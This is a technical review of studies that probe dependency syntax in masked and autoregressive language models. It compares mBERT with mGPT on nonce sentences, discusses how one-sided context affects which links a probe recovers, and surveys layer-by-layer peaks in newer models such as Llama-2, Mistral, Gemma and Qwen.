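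The ratio was above 1 for at least three quarters of the sentences in every setting. It was significantly higher for mGPT than for mBERT. Arps and colleagues had expected this difference because the words on both sides of a gap restrict what can fill it more than the words on the left alone, so mBERT has fewer plausible candidates even in nonsense sentences.

The English-only models showed the opposite pattern, with the masked model, RoBERTa, reacting more strongly than the autoregressive GPT-2. Arps and colleagues suspect that RoBERTa's training data overlaps with the English treebank, which would make the original sentences unusually predictable and inflate the ratios. Memorised phrases do produce extreme values. When "U.S. Senate Committee on Appropriations" became "Can Bay Committee on Williss'", mBERT's score rose about 36,000-fold and mGPT's about 1,000-fold.

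At the other extreme, some replacements make perfect sense. For example, "Can you cover for me today?" became "Can you go for me tomorrow?", and both models assigned the new sentence a higher probability than the original.

### The layer curves

Arps and colleagues trained DepProbe on the English Web Treebank at every layer of both models to find mGPT's best layer. They tested each probe on the original sentences and on their nonce versions.

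For labels (RelAcc), the two models have similar curves. Accuracy rises sharply in the lowest layers, levels off, and then declines towards the top, slightly in mGPT and more steeply in mBERT's highest layer. The nonce drop also grows over the lower layers and then holds steady. This growth makes sense if the early layers rely mostly on the word itself. A noun that is often a subject elsewhere can replace another subject, so its usual role still predicts the label. Later layers contain more information from the surrounding words, which SPUD disrupts.

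mBERT's scores for links (UAS) peak clearly in the middle layers. mGPT's scores vary much less with depth. They rise and fall unevenly, but no two neighbouring layers differ by more than 3.5 points. The nonce drop stays about the same throughout.

mGPT's best layer is 12 for both links and labels, a relative depth of 0.50. For mBERT, Arps and colleagues used layer 6 for links and layer 7 for labels, as Müller-Eberstein and colleagues had. (A sentence in their appendix gives these two layers the other way round, but the main text agrees with the original DepProbe results.)

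The position of the best layer means less for mGPT than for mBERT because mGPT's curve is so flat. The small jumps in the curve may still be real. In a pilot, Arps and colleagues repeated the probing with different random seeds, and the standard deviation for English UAS was only about 0.3 points. But the pilot's scores resemble mBERT's, so this low variation supports the jumps in mGPT only if mGPT's probes are equally stable. mGPT alternates between dense and sparse attention layers, which could make its curve uneven, but the curve alone cannot confirm that.

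The curves exist only for English, and Arps and colleagues picked mGPT's layer on the English test set. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues had tuned mBERT's layers on a separate development set. Picking the layer with the highest test score slightly inflates the result, which favours mGPT in English. mGPT still scores 15 points below mBERT there, so this bias cannot explain the gap. In the other four languages, the choice of layer could put mGPT at a disadvantage, because its best layer for Arabic, say, might not be 12. This risk is smaller for mBERT, whose best layer hardly varied across the 11 languages that Chi and colleagues tested. The flatness of mGPT's English curve suggests that a wrong choice would lower its score by only a few points.

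### Scores by language

Arps and colleagues trained a separate probe for each language and model. The table shows the score on the original test sentences, in per cent, and, in brackets, how many points it falls on the nonce sentences. The averages are unweighted.

| Language | RelAcc, mBERT | RelAcc, mGPT | UAS, mBERT | UAS, mGPT | LAS, mBERT | LAS, mGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 82.8 (5.5) | 85.2 (7.7) | 63.1 (7.3) | 59.5 (12.6) | 55.5 (8.3) | 53.4 (13.5) |
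| English | 87.1 (2.3) | 82.8 (5.2) | 74.2 (3.8) | 58.9 (5.5) | 67.9 (4.1) | 52.2 (6.5) |
| French | 89.3 (2.0) | 87.5 (2.8) | 76.0 (4.4) | 69.6 (6.2) | 70.4 (4.3) | 64.0 (6.7) |
| German | 92.7 (1.7) | 92.6 (3.6) | 84.4 (3.4) | 84.2 (6.8) | 80.2 (4.0) | 79.9 (8.1) |
| Russian | 88.2 (1.5) | 88.7 (3.0) | 75.4 (3.2) | 75.6 (5.4) | 69.2 (3.1) | 69.6 (6.0) |
| Average | 88.0 (2.6) | 87.4 (4.5) | 74.6 (4.4) | 69.6 (7.3) | 68.6 (4.8) | 63.8 (8.2) |

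The models are nearly equal on labels. mBERT leads by 4.3 points in English, and mGPT leads by 2.4 in Arabic. The Arabic result is fragile, because the pilot's average for Arabic labels was 84.6%, close to mGPT's 85.2%. The pilot's scores suggest that it used mBERT. If it did, small changes in the setup affect the results more than the random seed does.

On links, mBERT leads by 5 points on average, but the gap varies widely by language. The models are level in German and Russian, while mBERT leads by 3.6 points in Arabic, 6.4 in French and 15.3 in English. Any estimate of how much better the masked model encodes links therefore depends heavily on which languages it includes.

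Arps and colleagues point out that mGPT's training data emphasises Russian and related languages, which could explain why mGPT does well on those languages. They attribute both models' modest English scores to the small English treebank, which has 205,000 training tokens, compared with 224,000 for Arabic, 355,000 for French, 1.2 million for Russian and 2.75 million for German. Treebank size does correlate with DepProbe's LAS across the 13 languages that Müller-Eberstein and colleagues tested (Kendall's τ = 0.50).

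Both English probes trained on the same sentences, so the treebank's small size cannot by itself explain why mGPT scores so much lower than mBERT in English. But a small treebank might lower mGPT's score more, because its probe has more than twice as many weights to fit. The gap between the models vanishes only in the two languages with more than a million training tokens. Five languages are too few to separate this explanation from the others, but training the German probes on a sample the size of the English treebank would test it directly.

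### What the nonce drops mean

mGPT loses more than mBERT on nonce sentences in every language and on every measure. The largest difference is in Arabic, where UAS falls by 12.6 points for mGPT and by 7.3 for mBERT. Even so, most of the performance remains. mBERT keeps 85% of its LAS in Arabic and 94% to 96% in the other languages, and mGPT keeps 75% in Arabic and 88% to 91% elsewhere. Arps and colleagues conclude that the probe does find syntax that is independent of meaning.

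mGPT's scores also drop more than mBERT's in German and Russian, where the two models are nearly tied on ordinary sentences. In German, they are 0.3 points apart in LAS on ordinary sentences, but mBERT leads by 76.2% to 71.8% on nonce sentences. In Russian, mGPT is slightly ahead on ordinary sentences, but mBERT leads by 66.1% to 63.6% on nonce sentences. mGPT's scores on ordinary text in these languages therefore depended more than mBERT's on familiar combinations of words.

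Arps and colleagues attribute the difference to one-sided context. mGPT's vector for a word cannot reflect a head that comes later, so guesses may rely on typical word combinations instead. A small manual error analysis supported this explanation, and accuracy also varied with the direction of the link.

They also report that the drop is larger for links than for labels. In percentage points, this is true for both models in all five languages, but the pattern is less clear in the proportional growth of errors. For mBERT in German, wrong labels rise from 7.3% to 9.0% of words and wrong links from 15.6% to 19.0%, both increases of a little over a fifth. In all ten combinations of language and model, label errors grow by about the same proportion as link errors or by more. The table is therefore weak evidence that links depend more on meaning than labels do. The difference between the models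 is more robust. Errors still grow proportionally more for mGPT than for mBERT in nine of ten comparisons. The exception is English links, where mGPT gets 41% wrong before any words change.

Part of each drop may have causes other than a failure to encode syntax. The probes were trained on ordinary sentences, so they could fail on unusual vectors even where the tree is still present in some form. Replacing words can also create real ambiguity. In "she ate the soup with a spoon", the meaning makes it clear that "with a spoon" belongs to "ate". If replacement turns this into "she painted the letter with a window", the final phrase could just as well describe the letter, but the treebank still counts only the original attachment as correct. Such ambiguities make the drops look larger for both models. They do not obviously favour either one, so they are a bigger problem for estimating how much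 of a score comes from meaning than for comparing mBERT with mGPT.

### The check with RoBERTa and GPT-2

Arps and colleagues repeated the English experiment on RoBERTa and GPT-2. Both are English-only models with 12 layers, so unlike mBERT and mGPT, they don't differ in depth or mix of languages.

| Model | RelAcc | UAS | LAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 85.9 (2.5) | 70.9 (3.6) | 64.0 (4.0) |
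| GPT-2 | 82.4 (4.5) | 53.1 (3.6) | 47.1 (4.6) |

The masked model is again far ahead on links, by 17.8 points, but only 3.5 points ahead on labels. The English gap is therefore not specific to mGPT. The drops on nonce sentences are less consistent. GPT-2 loses more on labels, but both models lose the same amount on links, perhaps because GPT-2 starts with so few correct heads.

The researchers reused mBERT's layers, 6 and 7, for both models, and these may not be the best layers for GPT-2. However, *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (2026) gives some reason to think they are close to the best. It compares structural probes at 26 points in both BERT-base and GPT-2, and the best point in each model is number 16, about 60% of the way through. Layers 6 and 7 are 50% and 58% of the way through, so the mismatch is small and unlikely to account for most of the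 17.8-point gap.

Arps and colleagues contrast their result with a 2022 study by Eisape and colleagues, in which GPT-2 recovered undirected, unlabelled links about as well as masked models. Direction may explain part of the difference, since a wrongly chosen root lowers UAS but not UUAS. Computing UUAS for the same probes would show how much of the autoregressive models' deficit comes from direction.

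### Other differences between the models

Arps and colleagues acknowledge that separating the effects of training data, tokenizer and hyperparameters would require training models with many different combinations of them. mGPT is much larger than mBERT and was trained on more text, which should generally help it, so size does not explain mBERT's lead on links.

The tokenizer could work against mGPT. Shliazhko and colleagues chose byte-level byte-pair encoding, which builds word pieces from individual bytes, after comparing five schemes on small versions of the model. It gave the lowest perplexity, 6.94 against 7.99 for the next best scheme, but they did not compare the schemes on syntax. Averaging the vectors of a word's pieces may also put mGPT at a disadvantage. In mBERT, each piece's vector can draw on the whole word. In mGPT, it can draw only on that piece and the text before it, so the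 average combines the last piece's vector, which can reflect the whole word, with others that cannot. Using only the last piece's vector might raise mGPT's scores, especially in languages whose words the tokenizer often splits.

*Seq vs Seq* (2025) introduces pairs of encoders and decoders (here, masked and autoregressive models) that are better matched than mBERT and mGPT, with the same data, architecture and training recipe. It also includes models trained further on the other objective. On MNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, an encoder with 400 million parameters outperformed a decoder with 1 billion, even after the decoder had been trained further on the masked objective. Measuring DepProbe scores at each layer of such pairs would show how much of the gap between mBERT and mGPT comes from the training objective.

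## How can a model that sees only earlier words represent a whole tree?

In five of the snake question's seven links, the dependent comes before its head, so mGPT computes the dependent's vector without access to the head. GPT-2 also reads left to right, but despite the same limitation, it recovers undirected trees about as well as BERT in some tests.

### How a distance can use later words

A distance probe compares two vectors, and one of them always belongs to the later word. If word $i$ comes before word $j$, then

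$$h_i=f(w_1,\dots,w_i),\qquad h_j=f(w_1,\dots,w_j)$$

The vector $h_i$ contains nothing about the later word $j$, but $h_j$ can contain information about both words. The model can therefore place "refuse" close to "why" in the probe's space, even though the position of "why" is already fixed.

This does not help when a later word changes the relation between two earlier ones. In "even though the band left the party", most readers take "the party" as the object of "left". If the next words are "went on", "the party" becomes the subject of "went", and "left" has no object. "Left" and "party" are one link apart in the first reading and two in the second, with "went" between them. By the time the model reads "went", it can no longer move the vectors for "left" and "party" apart.

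The decoded tree can still be correct, because a minimum spanning tree depends only on which distances are shortest. Suppose the squared distance between "left" and "party" is 1, and "went" is halfway between them, at a squared distance of 0.25 from each. The tree keeps the two shortest links among the three words, so it correctly drops the link between "left" and "party", even though the distance between them is still wrong.

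Eisape, Gangireddy and colleagues (2022) observed this in GPT-2 in *Probing for Incremental Parse States in Autoregressive Language Models*. When the model had read as far as "party", the decoded tree attached "party" to "left". The vector for "went" then fell between the vectors for those two words, closer to "party" than "left" was, and the tree changed to the second reading.

### How close GPT-2 comes to BERT

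Eisape and colleagues applied Hewitt and Manning's probe to each layer of GPT-2, starting from the embeddings, and compared the scores with those of BERT's best layer. They report that GPT-2 recovers trees almost as well as masked models of similar size. Their example is the largest version, GPT-2 XL, which matches BERT-base's rank correlation of 0.85. However, GPT-2 XL has about 1.5 billion parameters, while BERT-base has only 110 million. A high rank correlation is also easier to reach than a high UUAS.

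More recent work also finds the two kinds of model similar on undirected trees. *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* breaks UUAS down by grammatical relation in three masked models (BERT-base, DeBERTa-v3 and ModernBERT) and two autoregressive ones (GPT-2 and the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J). In all five, accuracy falls steeply over the first few words of distance between head and dependent, then levels off, and relations with more varied heads are harder to recover.

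The same paper suggests that the models may find these links differently. In most of the attention patterns that earlier work on BERT had matched to syntactic relations, the dependent attends to its head. In an autoregressive model, the dependent can do this only when the head comes first. Otherwise the head has to attend to the dependent.

### Probing an unfinished sentence

The structural probe always produces a complete tree, so it cannot leave "party" unattached until its head appears. It also gives no probabilities for competing readings. Eisape and colleagues therefore based new probes on a type of parser that builds a tree as it reads. The parser keeps a stack of partial trees, and at each step it either links the top two or reads the next word. For example, after reading "why does my snake", it has attached "my" to "snake", while "why", "does" and "snake" stay on the stack until it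 can attach them to "refuse".

They tested three ways of predicting the parser's next step from GPT-2's vectors:

- The geometric probe uses distance. If $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the top words of the two partial trees, the probability of reading on is

$$P(\text{read next word})=\sigma\!\left(\frac{d_B(h_{s_1},h_{s_2})-\tau}{\beta}\right)$$

Here $\sigma$ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, $\tau$ is a threshold, and $\beta$ controls how sharply the probability changes around $\tau$. If the probe links the words instead, their predicted depths determine which one is the head. The MLP probe passes the same two vectors through a small neural network. The no-stack probe uses the vectors of all earlier words and the parser's previous steps.

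The MLP probe parsed more accurately than the geometric one. The no-stack probe predicted individual steps better than the MLP probe but produced worse trees. Eisape and colleagues conclude that GPT-2's representation of syntax may be stack-based but need not be geometric. The comparison with the geometric probe is weak evidence for this, because an MLP can compute relations that the vectors do not encode directly.

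They also tested whether the probes agree with GPT-2's predictions. Replacing "left" with "performed", which takes no object here, rules out the first reading. GPT-2 then gave "went on" a higher probability, and the MLP probe also shifted towards the second reading.

Finally, they edited the vectors. For a chosen parser step $a$, they repeatedly changed a vector in the direction that made the probe favour that step:

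$$\hat h=h+\epsilon\,\nabla_h P_{\text{probe}}(a\mid h)$$

Edits based on the MLP probe made continuations that fit the chosen reading more likely, in both GPT-2 and GPT-2 XL. The strongest effect was at layer 2 of the small GPT-2, where continuations of the "went on" type became about eight times as likely. (Eisape and colleagues also give this as 3 nats, which would be a factor of 20. Eightfold is 3 bits.)

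Edits based on the other two probes did not have the expected effect. Even the MLP edits did not have the predicted effect on control continuations that fit both readings or neither, and Eisape and colleagues describe the effects of the MLP edits as small in absolute terms. The experiment is some evidence that GPT-2 uses information the MLP probe finds, but it is not evidence that GPT-2 keeps a stack. In *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, Hanna and Mueller (2024) object that the probe assumes a specific mechanism that the model is unlikely to encode.

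### Keeping two readings open

Hanna and Mueller nevertheless used the MLP probe to study ambiguity in Pythia-70m, a six-layer autoregressive model. They trained a probe on each layer and measured UAS and UUAS on English newspaper text. The scores were similar to those for GPT-2 except at the last layer, where UAS was unusually low. They take this to mean that the last layer does not capture the direction of links.

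They then applied the probes to 48 unfinished sentences of two types. In "After the politician signed the bill", the bill could be the object of "signed" or the subject of a verb still to come. In "The guitarist knew the song", the song could be the object of "knew" or the start of a clause, as in "knew the song was too long". The probes favoured the object reading for the first type and the clause reading for the second at every layer except the last, and neither reading's probability fell to zero.

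If the model keeps both readings of an ambiguous sentence available, a later word can determine which is correct without any change to earlier vectors. But the probes are only weak evidence that the model keeps both, because they usually still gave a reading some probability after Hanna and Mueller replaced the verbs to rule it out.

The stronger evidence comes from sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into features that are easier to interpret. Some features respond to subjects and others to objects. On the ambiguous sentences, more than half of the features supporting each reading were active.

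### Does direction explain mGPT's deficit?

GPT-2 comes close to BERT on undirected trees, but mGPT trails mBERT by 15 points in English when DepProbe recovers directed trees. Arps and colleagues suggest that the difference shows up when trees are directed and labelled, but not when they are undirected. Judging by their own figures for English, though, direction seems to explain little of the gap.

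Arps and colleagues report UAS separately for links in each direction, along with the share of words in each group. Only the roots belong to neither group, so we can use the overall scores to estimate how often each probe finds the root. By this estimate, mGPT's probe finds it about three points less often than mBERT's. Because the published figures are rounded, the gap could be larger, but at most about seven points.

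When DepProbe picks the wrong root, only the words on the path between that root and the true one get wrong heads, usually a few words in a sentence of about 14. Even a seven-point difference in root accuracy would therefore lower mGPT's UAS by only one or two points. Most of the 15-point UAS gap must come from links that the probe misses altogether, so mGPT should score lower than mBERT on UUAS too.

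This is an inference from rounded figures, and it covers only English. If it is right, the contrast with GPT-2 has other causes. Eisape and colleagues' clearest example of parity uses a much larger model and a more lenient measure. The two probes also treat distances and punctuation differently. Running both probes on mGPT with the same treebank would show how much the results depend on the choice of probe.

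### Links whose head comes later

Arps and colleagues attribute mGPT's deficit to its one-sided context. If they are right, mGPT should fall further behind when a word's head comes after it. Dependency labels are a particularly direct test because DepProbe predicts each word's label from that word's vector alone.

The table gives their results on ordinary sentences by direction, using their names for the directions. Each cell shows mBERT's score, then mGPT's.

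| Language | RelAcc, "left" | RelAcc, "right" | UAS, "left" | UAS, "right" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 77.8 / 81.8 | 92.7 / 91.9 | 63.1 / 60.0 | 60.9 / 56.0 |
| English | 75.4 / 75.4 | 94.5 / 87.4 | 65.8 / 54.3 | 78.0 / 58.7 |
| French | 79.3 / 81.1 | 96.2 / 92.1 | 69.6 / 66.5 | 79.3 / 70.5 |
| German | 85.7 / 88.3 | 95.9 / 94.5 | 75.4 / 77.0 | 87.8 / 86.7 |
| Russian | 81.4 / 84.9 | 93.3 / 91.5 | 70.5 / 71.7 | 77.7 / 77.0 |

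Arps and colleagues define a "left" link as one where the dependent comes before its head. Under that definition, the table contradicts their explanation. mGPT would match or beat mBERT on labels in all five languages when the head has not yet appeared. In English UAS, mBERT would lead by 19.3 points when the head comes first and by 11.5 when it comes later.

However, the definition is probably the wrong way round. Arps and colleagues count 67% of Arabic links as "left", but in Arabic the head usually comes first:

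- Chen and Gerdes, in *Classifying Languages by Dependency Structure*, rank Arabic as the most head-initial language in the UD treebanks they compared.
- *Dependency Parsing with Bottom-up Hierarchical Pointer Networks* (2021) covers the same Arabic treebank. Among links spanning more than four words, only 10.3% have the dependent first.
- *I3rab* (2020) reports that under 10% of links have this order in each of two small Arabic datasets.

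English has the opposite problem: only 37% of its links count as "left", although many common English words come before their heads. *Parsing Universal Dependencies without training* (2017), for example, attaches determiners and auxiliaries to a word on their right.

The scores use the same labelling as the shares. If the English shares were swapped but the scores were not, mBERT's accuracy on roots would have to exceed 100% to produce its overall RelAcc. "Left" therefore almost certainly means that the head comes first in both. This too is an inference, but the rest of this section relies on it.

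With the directions corrected, the table supports the one-sided-context explanation. When the head comes first, mGPT equals mBERT on labels in English and leads by 1.8 to 4.0 points in the other four languages. When the head comes later, mGPT trails in every language, by 0.8 to 7.1 points. Its label score relative to mBERT's therefore drops by 4 to 7 points from earlier to later heads in all five languages. For UAS, the relative drop ranges from 1.8 points in Arabic to 7.8 in English.

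The two groups also contain different kinds of relations, which could explain some of this gap. In these languages, determiners and subjects often come before their heads, while objects usually follow theirs. mBERT might be better at the relations in one group for reasons unrelated to context. French adjectives, which occur in both groups, would allow a comparison within a single relation.

### What happens when a parser can look ahead?

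Ezquerro, Gómez-Rodríguez and Vilares (2023), in *On the Challenges of Fully Incremental Neural Dependency Parsing*, tested the effect of one-sided context by giving left-to-right parsers access to later words. They trained parsers for 12 UD treebanks, built on several left-to-right models, including mGPT. The best of these parsers scored on average 11.2 UAS points below the best parser with a two-sided encoder. The gap ranged from 5.3 points in Telugu to 23.1 in Chinese.

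How much worse the parser did with only earlier words depended on when it had to identify the head. Some versions had to give the head's position as soon as they read the dependent, even if the head had not appeared. Others marked links with pairs of brackets, so they could open a bracket at the dependent and close it when the head appeared.

| Average UAS | No lookahead | One later word | Two later words |
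|---|---|---|---|
| Head position given immediately | 65.3 | 77.9 | 79.9 |
| Links marked with brackets | 75.4 | 77.8 | 80.0 |

Without lookahead, parsers that could wait for a word's head scored 10 points higher than those that had to commit immediately. This advantage disappeared when the parsers could see one word ahead. In English and Chinese, the parsers that had to commit immediately lost most of their accuracy on links whose head came later. A distance probe resembles the bracket version because a link can be determined at the later of its two words, which may be why an autoregressive model can do well on undirected trees.

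### What one-sided context leaves unexplained

Heads that mGPT has not yet seen cannot explain all of its deficit, because in English mBERT leads by 11.5 UAS points even when the head comes before its dependent. Later words may still matter here, since the words after a preposition can help decide what the phrase modifies. But mGPT cannot see later words in any language, and in German and Russian it is slightly ahead of mBERT when the head comes first.

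One-sided context does not always reduce accuracy much, either. When a word's head comes later in the sentence, mBERT's UAS lead is only 1.1 points in German and 0.7 in Russian, the two languages with the largest treebanks.

The results on nonce sentences fit the explanation less well. mGPT loses more UAS than mBERT on these sentences in both directions, but the difference is larger when the head comes first (2.5 to 6.8 points) than when it comes later (0.9 to 2.8 points). If mGPT depended on familiar word combinations mainly because it had not yet seen the head, the difference should be larger when the head comes later. One possible reason for the observed pattern is that links with the head first more often join two content words, both of which SPUD can replace, while links to determiners and auxiliaries keep at least one familiar word.

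## Does the middle-layer peak appear in other autoregressive models?

In English, probes also recover dependency trees best around the middle layers of Llama-2, Mistral and 13 newer autoregressive models. There is much less evidence from other languages, and none of the multilingual studies below measures tree recovery layer by layer.

### What the literature as a whole shows

Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda (2026), in *The Grammar of Transformers*, reviewed 337 articles on syntax in transformer language models, with a cut-off of July 2025. For 56 probing studies, they recorded where in the model syntactic scores were highest, which was most often the middle layers. They show the counts for each location only in a chart and don't separate masked from autoregressive models.

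The result probably reflects mainly masked models. Of the 337 articles, 59% cover only masked or other bidirectional models, 28% cover only autoregressive ones, and 13% cover both. BERT alone accounts for 30% of the results in the database, and BERT with its variants for 58%. Studies of autoregressive models rarely use probing as their main method. Graichen and colleagues suspect that timing explains this, since most of these studies date from 2024 and 2025, when probing had become less popular. English is the only language studied in 69% of the articles and is included in 91%.

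Many of the 56 studies probe the same few models, so they don't amount to 56 independent confirmations. They also cover different properties, from parts of speech to whole trees, and "middle" is a loose category. Only individual experiments can show whether the pattern holds for autoregressive models.

### Llama-2 and Mistral

*A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models* (Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues, 2024) compares BERT-large with two autoregressive models, Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B. Its polar probe recovers labelled, directed trees with a single matrix $B$, whereas DepProbe needs two. The distance between two words shows whether they are linked, as in the structural probe, and the direction from one to the other shows the type of relation.

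Write $s=h_i-h_j$ for the difference between the vectors of two linked words, and $t(s)$ for the label of their link. Training minimises the structural probe's distance loss plus $\lambda$ times an angular loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_A=\operatorname*{mean}_{s,s'}\Big(\cos(Bs,Bs')-\mathbb{1}[t(s)=t(s')]\Big)^2$$

The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the two links have the same label and 0 otherwise. The loss is therefore lowest when, for example, all subject links point the same way and are perpendicular to all object links. To label a new link, the probe compares the link's direction with the average direction of each relation in the training data. Swapping the head and the dependent reverses the vector, so the sign of the cosine shows which word is the head.

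All three models scored highest at layer 16, with an LAS of 70.2% for BERT-large, 62.9% for Llama-2 and 60.6% for Mistral. BERT-large has 24 layers and the other two have 32, so the peak is at a relative depth of 0.67 in BERT-large and 0.50 in the autoregressive models.

The number of processing steps cannot in general matter more than relative depth, even though layer 16 is the best layer in all three models. In Llama-3.2-1B, layer 16 is the final layer, and tree scores decline before it, as the experiments in the next part show.

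BERT-large also scored 7 to 10 points higher than the autoregressive models, although those models have about 20 times as many parameters. Arps and colleagues found a larger gap of 15.7 points between mBERT and mGPT, using DepProbe on the same English treebank. The two comparisons used different probes as well as different models, so the smaller gap doesn't show that larger autoregressive models come closer to masked ones.

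The middle-layer peak also appears for semantic relations. *Polar probe linearly decodes semantic structures from LLMs* (2026) applies the method to relations described in a text, such as those in family trees and metro maps. In Llama-3-8B, the middle layers again gave the best results, but scores fell less in the deeper layers than they did in the earlier work on syntax.

### Thirteen newer models

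Chen and Chin (2026) provide the broadest evidence in *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies*. They trained a structural probe with 64 dimensions at every layer of 13 models from the Gemma-3, Llama-3, Mistral and Qwen families. The models have 1 to 27 billion parameters and 16 to 62 layers. In all 13, tree recovery rises from the embedding layer to a plateau in the middle of the network, then declines moderately towards the output.

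The highest UUAS in each model was between 56% and 67%. On the development sentences of the same treebank, mBERT reached 78% with the probe of Müller-Eberstein and colleagues. Differences between the two probes may explain some of the gap, but it still suggests that autoregressive models score lower on undirected trees as well as directed ones, and that size alone does not remove the difference. However, GPT-2 nearly matched BERT on undirected links, which is evidence against a general gap on undirected trees.

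Chen and Chin's main question was whether the vectors encode distinctions that UD leaves out. They built 1,000 sets of three English questions, such as:

- What did she see him eat? (bare verb)
- What did she expect him to eat? (infinitive)
- What did she think he ate? (finite verb, which carries tense)

In the intended UD analysis, the distance between "him" or "he" and the verb after it is one link in all three questions. "What" is two links from "him" or "he" in all three. A probe that reproduced UD distances perfectly would therefore give the same values each time. The actual distances differed:

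| Word pair | Links in UD | Infinitive compared with bare verb | Finite compared with bare verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| "him/he" and "eat/ate" | 1 | farther apart in all 13 models | closer together in all 13 models |
| "what" and "him/he" | 2 | farther apart in 10 of 13 models | farther apart in all 13 models |

These effects appear across most layers. The subject and verb of the finite clause were significantly closer together at 64% to 95% of the layers, depending on the model. In the infinitive, they were significantly farther apart at 55% to 100% of the layers. For "what" and the subject of the finite clause, the effect appeared at 94% of the layers in the median model.

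Chen and Chin offer one possible explanation based on phases, the units that Minimalist grammar, a branch of generative linguistics, uses to build sentences. A finite clause adds a phase that contains both the subject and the verb, and they propose that this brings their vectors closer together. In the infinitive, a phase boundary separates the two words, and no phase within the clause contains both.

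Simpler explanations could explain part of the pattern. The word "to" separates subject and verb in the infinitive, which could explain why they are farther apart there, but not why they are closer in the finite clause. Agreement between "he" and a tensed verb might explain that. The choice of main verb could matter too, so Chen and Chin also compared finite and infinitive clauses after "expect". The finite pair was still closer than the infinitive pair in all 13 models. But in four of them, the finite pair was slightly farther apart compared with the bare verb, so the reversal of sign depends partly on the main verb.

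In a further experiment, Chen and Chin left the words of a question unchanged but replaced its main verb's vector at an early layer with the main verb's vector from another question. Inserting the vector for "think" into the infinitive question, for example, should move "what" and "him" apart and bring "him" and "eat" together. Inserting the vector for "expect" into the finite question should do the reverse. In 8 of the 13 models, both swaps moved both pairs as predicted. In Gemma-3-1B and Qwen2.5-7B, the distance from "what" changed in the wrong direction in both swaps. The experiment shows that the main verb's vector influences these distances in later layers, but it does not test whether the model's predictions depend on them.

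### Why an effect at most layers is compatible with a peak

A high UUAS requires the probe to place the right pairs of words closest together throughout each sentence, while the clause effect requires only that one distance shift consistently between two types of sentence.

The shifts are small, roughly 0.1 to 0.5 on distances of 2 to 3. Suppose the distance between subject and verb at a late layer averages 2.5 with a bare verb and 2.3 in a finite clause, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group. The probe could get many individual links wrong at that layer, but with 1,000 sentences of each type, the difference of 0.2 is more than four times its standard error, so a statistical test would detect it easily. The share of layers with a significant effect therefore measures how widely some trace of the distinction is present, not where it is strongest or where whole trees are easiest to recover.

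Chen and Chin report this share because they consider it opportunistic to report only the best layer. In their data, the effects of the infinitive and the finite clause on the distance from "what" never peaked at the same layer of a model, a difference that reporting only the best layer can hide.

A method that uses no syntactic training data also points to the middle layers. *StructLens* (Sakajo, Hudi and colleagues, 2026) links each token to the earlier token with the most similar vector, then measures the share of connected four-token groups that form an unbroken stretch of text. In Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, this share rises over the first half of the layers and falls over the second. Shuffling the input lowers it. The measure doesn't test whether the links are grammatical, since a chain connecting every token to the one before it would score 100%, but the pattern suggests that the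 middle layers organise neighbouring words differently from the other layers.

### Multilingual models

Gemma-3 and Qwen3 handle many languages, but Chen and Chin tested them only in English. Most studies of autoregressive models in several languages either measured something other than dependency trees or did not report results for each layer.

BLOOM is an autoregressive model that the BigScience collaboration trained on 46 natural languages. *BLOOM* (2022), the paper that introduced it, probed the full model, with 176 billion parameters, and a version with 1.7 billion for grammatical features of words, such as number, mood and person, in 17 languages. The smaller version usually did as well as the full model or better. However, the paper averaged the scores over all layers and left the analysis of individual layers to later work.

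Wang, Minervini and Ponti (2024), in *Probing the Emergence of Cross-lingual Alignment during LLM Training*, compared seven evenly spaced layers of the 560-million-parameter BLOOM. For each language and grammatical feature, they found the 50 vector dimensions most useful to a probe, then counted how many of those dimensions each pair of languages shared. The overlap was largest for number and gender, where it peaked at layers 13 and 17 of 25. It varied less with depth for case, mood and tense. This fits a middle-layer pattern, but the overlap measures whether languages encode a feature in the same dimensions, not how accurately a probe can read it. Two languages could each encode gender clearly in different dimensions and have no overlap.

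Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) came closest to a multilingual test of dependency relations in *Are Structural Concepts Universal in Transformer Language Models?* They probed mBERT in 43 languages and LLaMA-7B, from the first version of Llama, in 20. A linear map placed each dependency link near the average position for its relation, and these averages were arranged similarly across languages in both models. They published layer-by-layer curves only for mBERT, where layers 7 and 8 were again best for relations. For LLaMA, they concluded that a more expressive probe is needed to extract relations well.

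*Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Neurons in Multilingual Language Models* (Mueller, Xia and Linzen, 2022) reports layer patterns for subject-verb agreement in XGLM, another multilingual autoregressive model, but these come from changing neuron activations, not from probe scores. *Encoded but Not Decoded* (2026) includes Chinese and German as well as English, but it tests whether models can identify a verb's understood subject and has only 16 items per language.

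*Exploring Multilingual Probing in Large Language Models* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) includes layer curves for Qwen and Gemma models in 16 languages, but it does not test syntax. Its probes predict whether a statement such as "The city of Lyon is in France" is true, and whether an opinion of a hotel is positive. Li and colleagues rewrote the abstract for the published version in August 2025 to say that the study examines "linguistic structures", but the listed findings are the same.

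Accuracy on the city statements rises with depth in languages such as English and French and peaks around layer 11. In languages with less training text, such as Tamil and Kazakh, it changes little. Some final-layer scores are well below the 50% expected from guessing, including 33% for Burmese in the smallest Qwen model. This suggests a problem with the data or the setup, possibly the machine translation, so the flat curves are weak evidence even about factual knowledge.

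### Peaks by relative depth

The table puts these results beside the earlier ones for mBERT, mGPT and GPT-2.

| Model | What the researchers measured | Language | Best layer | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mBERT (masked) | links, DepProbe | English | 6 of 12 | 0.50 |
| mBERT (masked) | labels, DepProbe | English | 7 of 12 | 0.58 |
| BERT-large (masked) | labelled trees, polar probe | English | 16 of 24 | 0.67 |
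| GPT-2 | links, structural probe | English | point 16 of 26 | about 0.60 |
| mGPT | links and labels, DepProbe | English | 12 of 24 | 0.50 |
| Llama-2-7B | labelled trees, polar probe | English | 16 of 32 | 0.50 |
| Mistral-7B | labelled trees, polar probe | English | 16 of 32 | 0.50 |
| 13 models, 1 to 27 billion parameters | links, structural probe | English | a plateau | around the middle |
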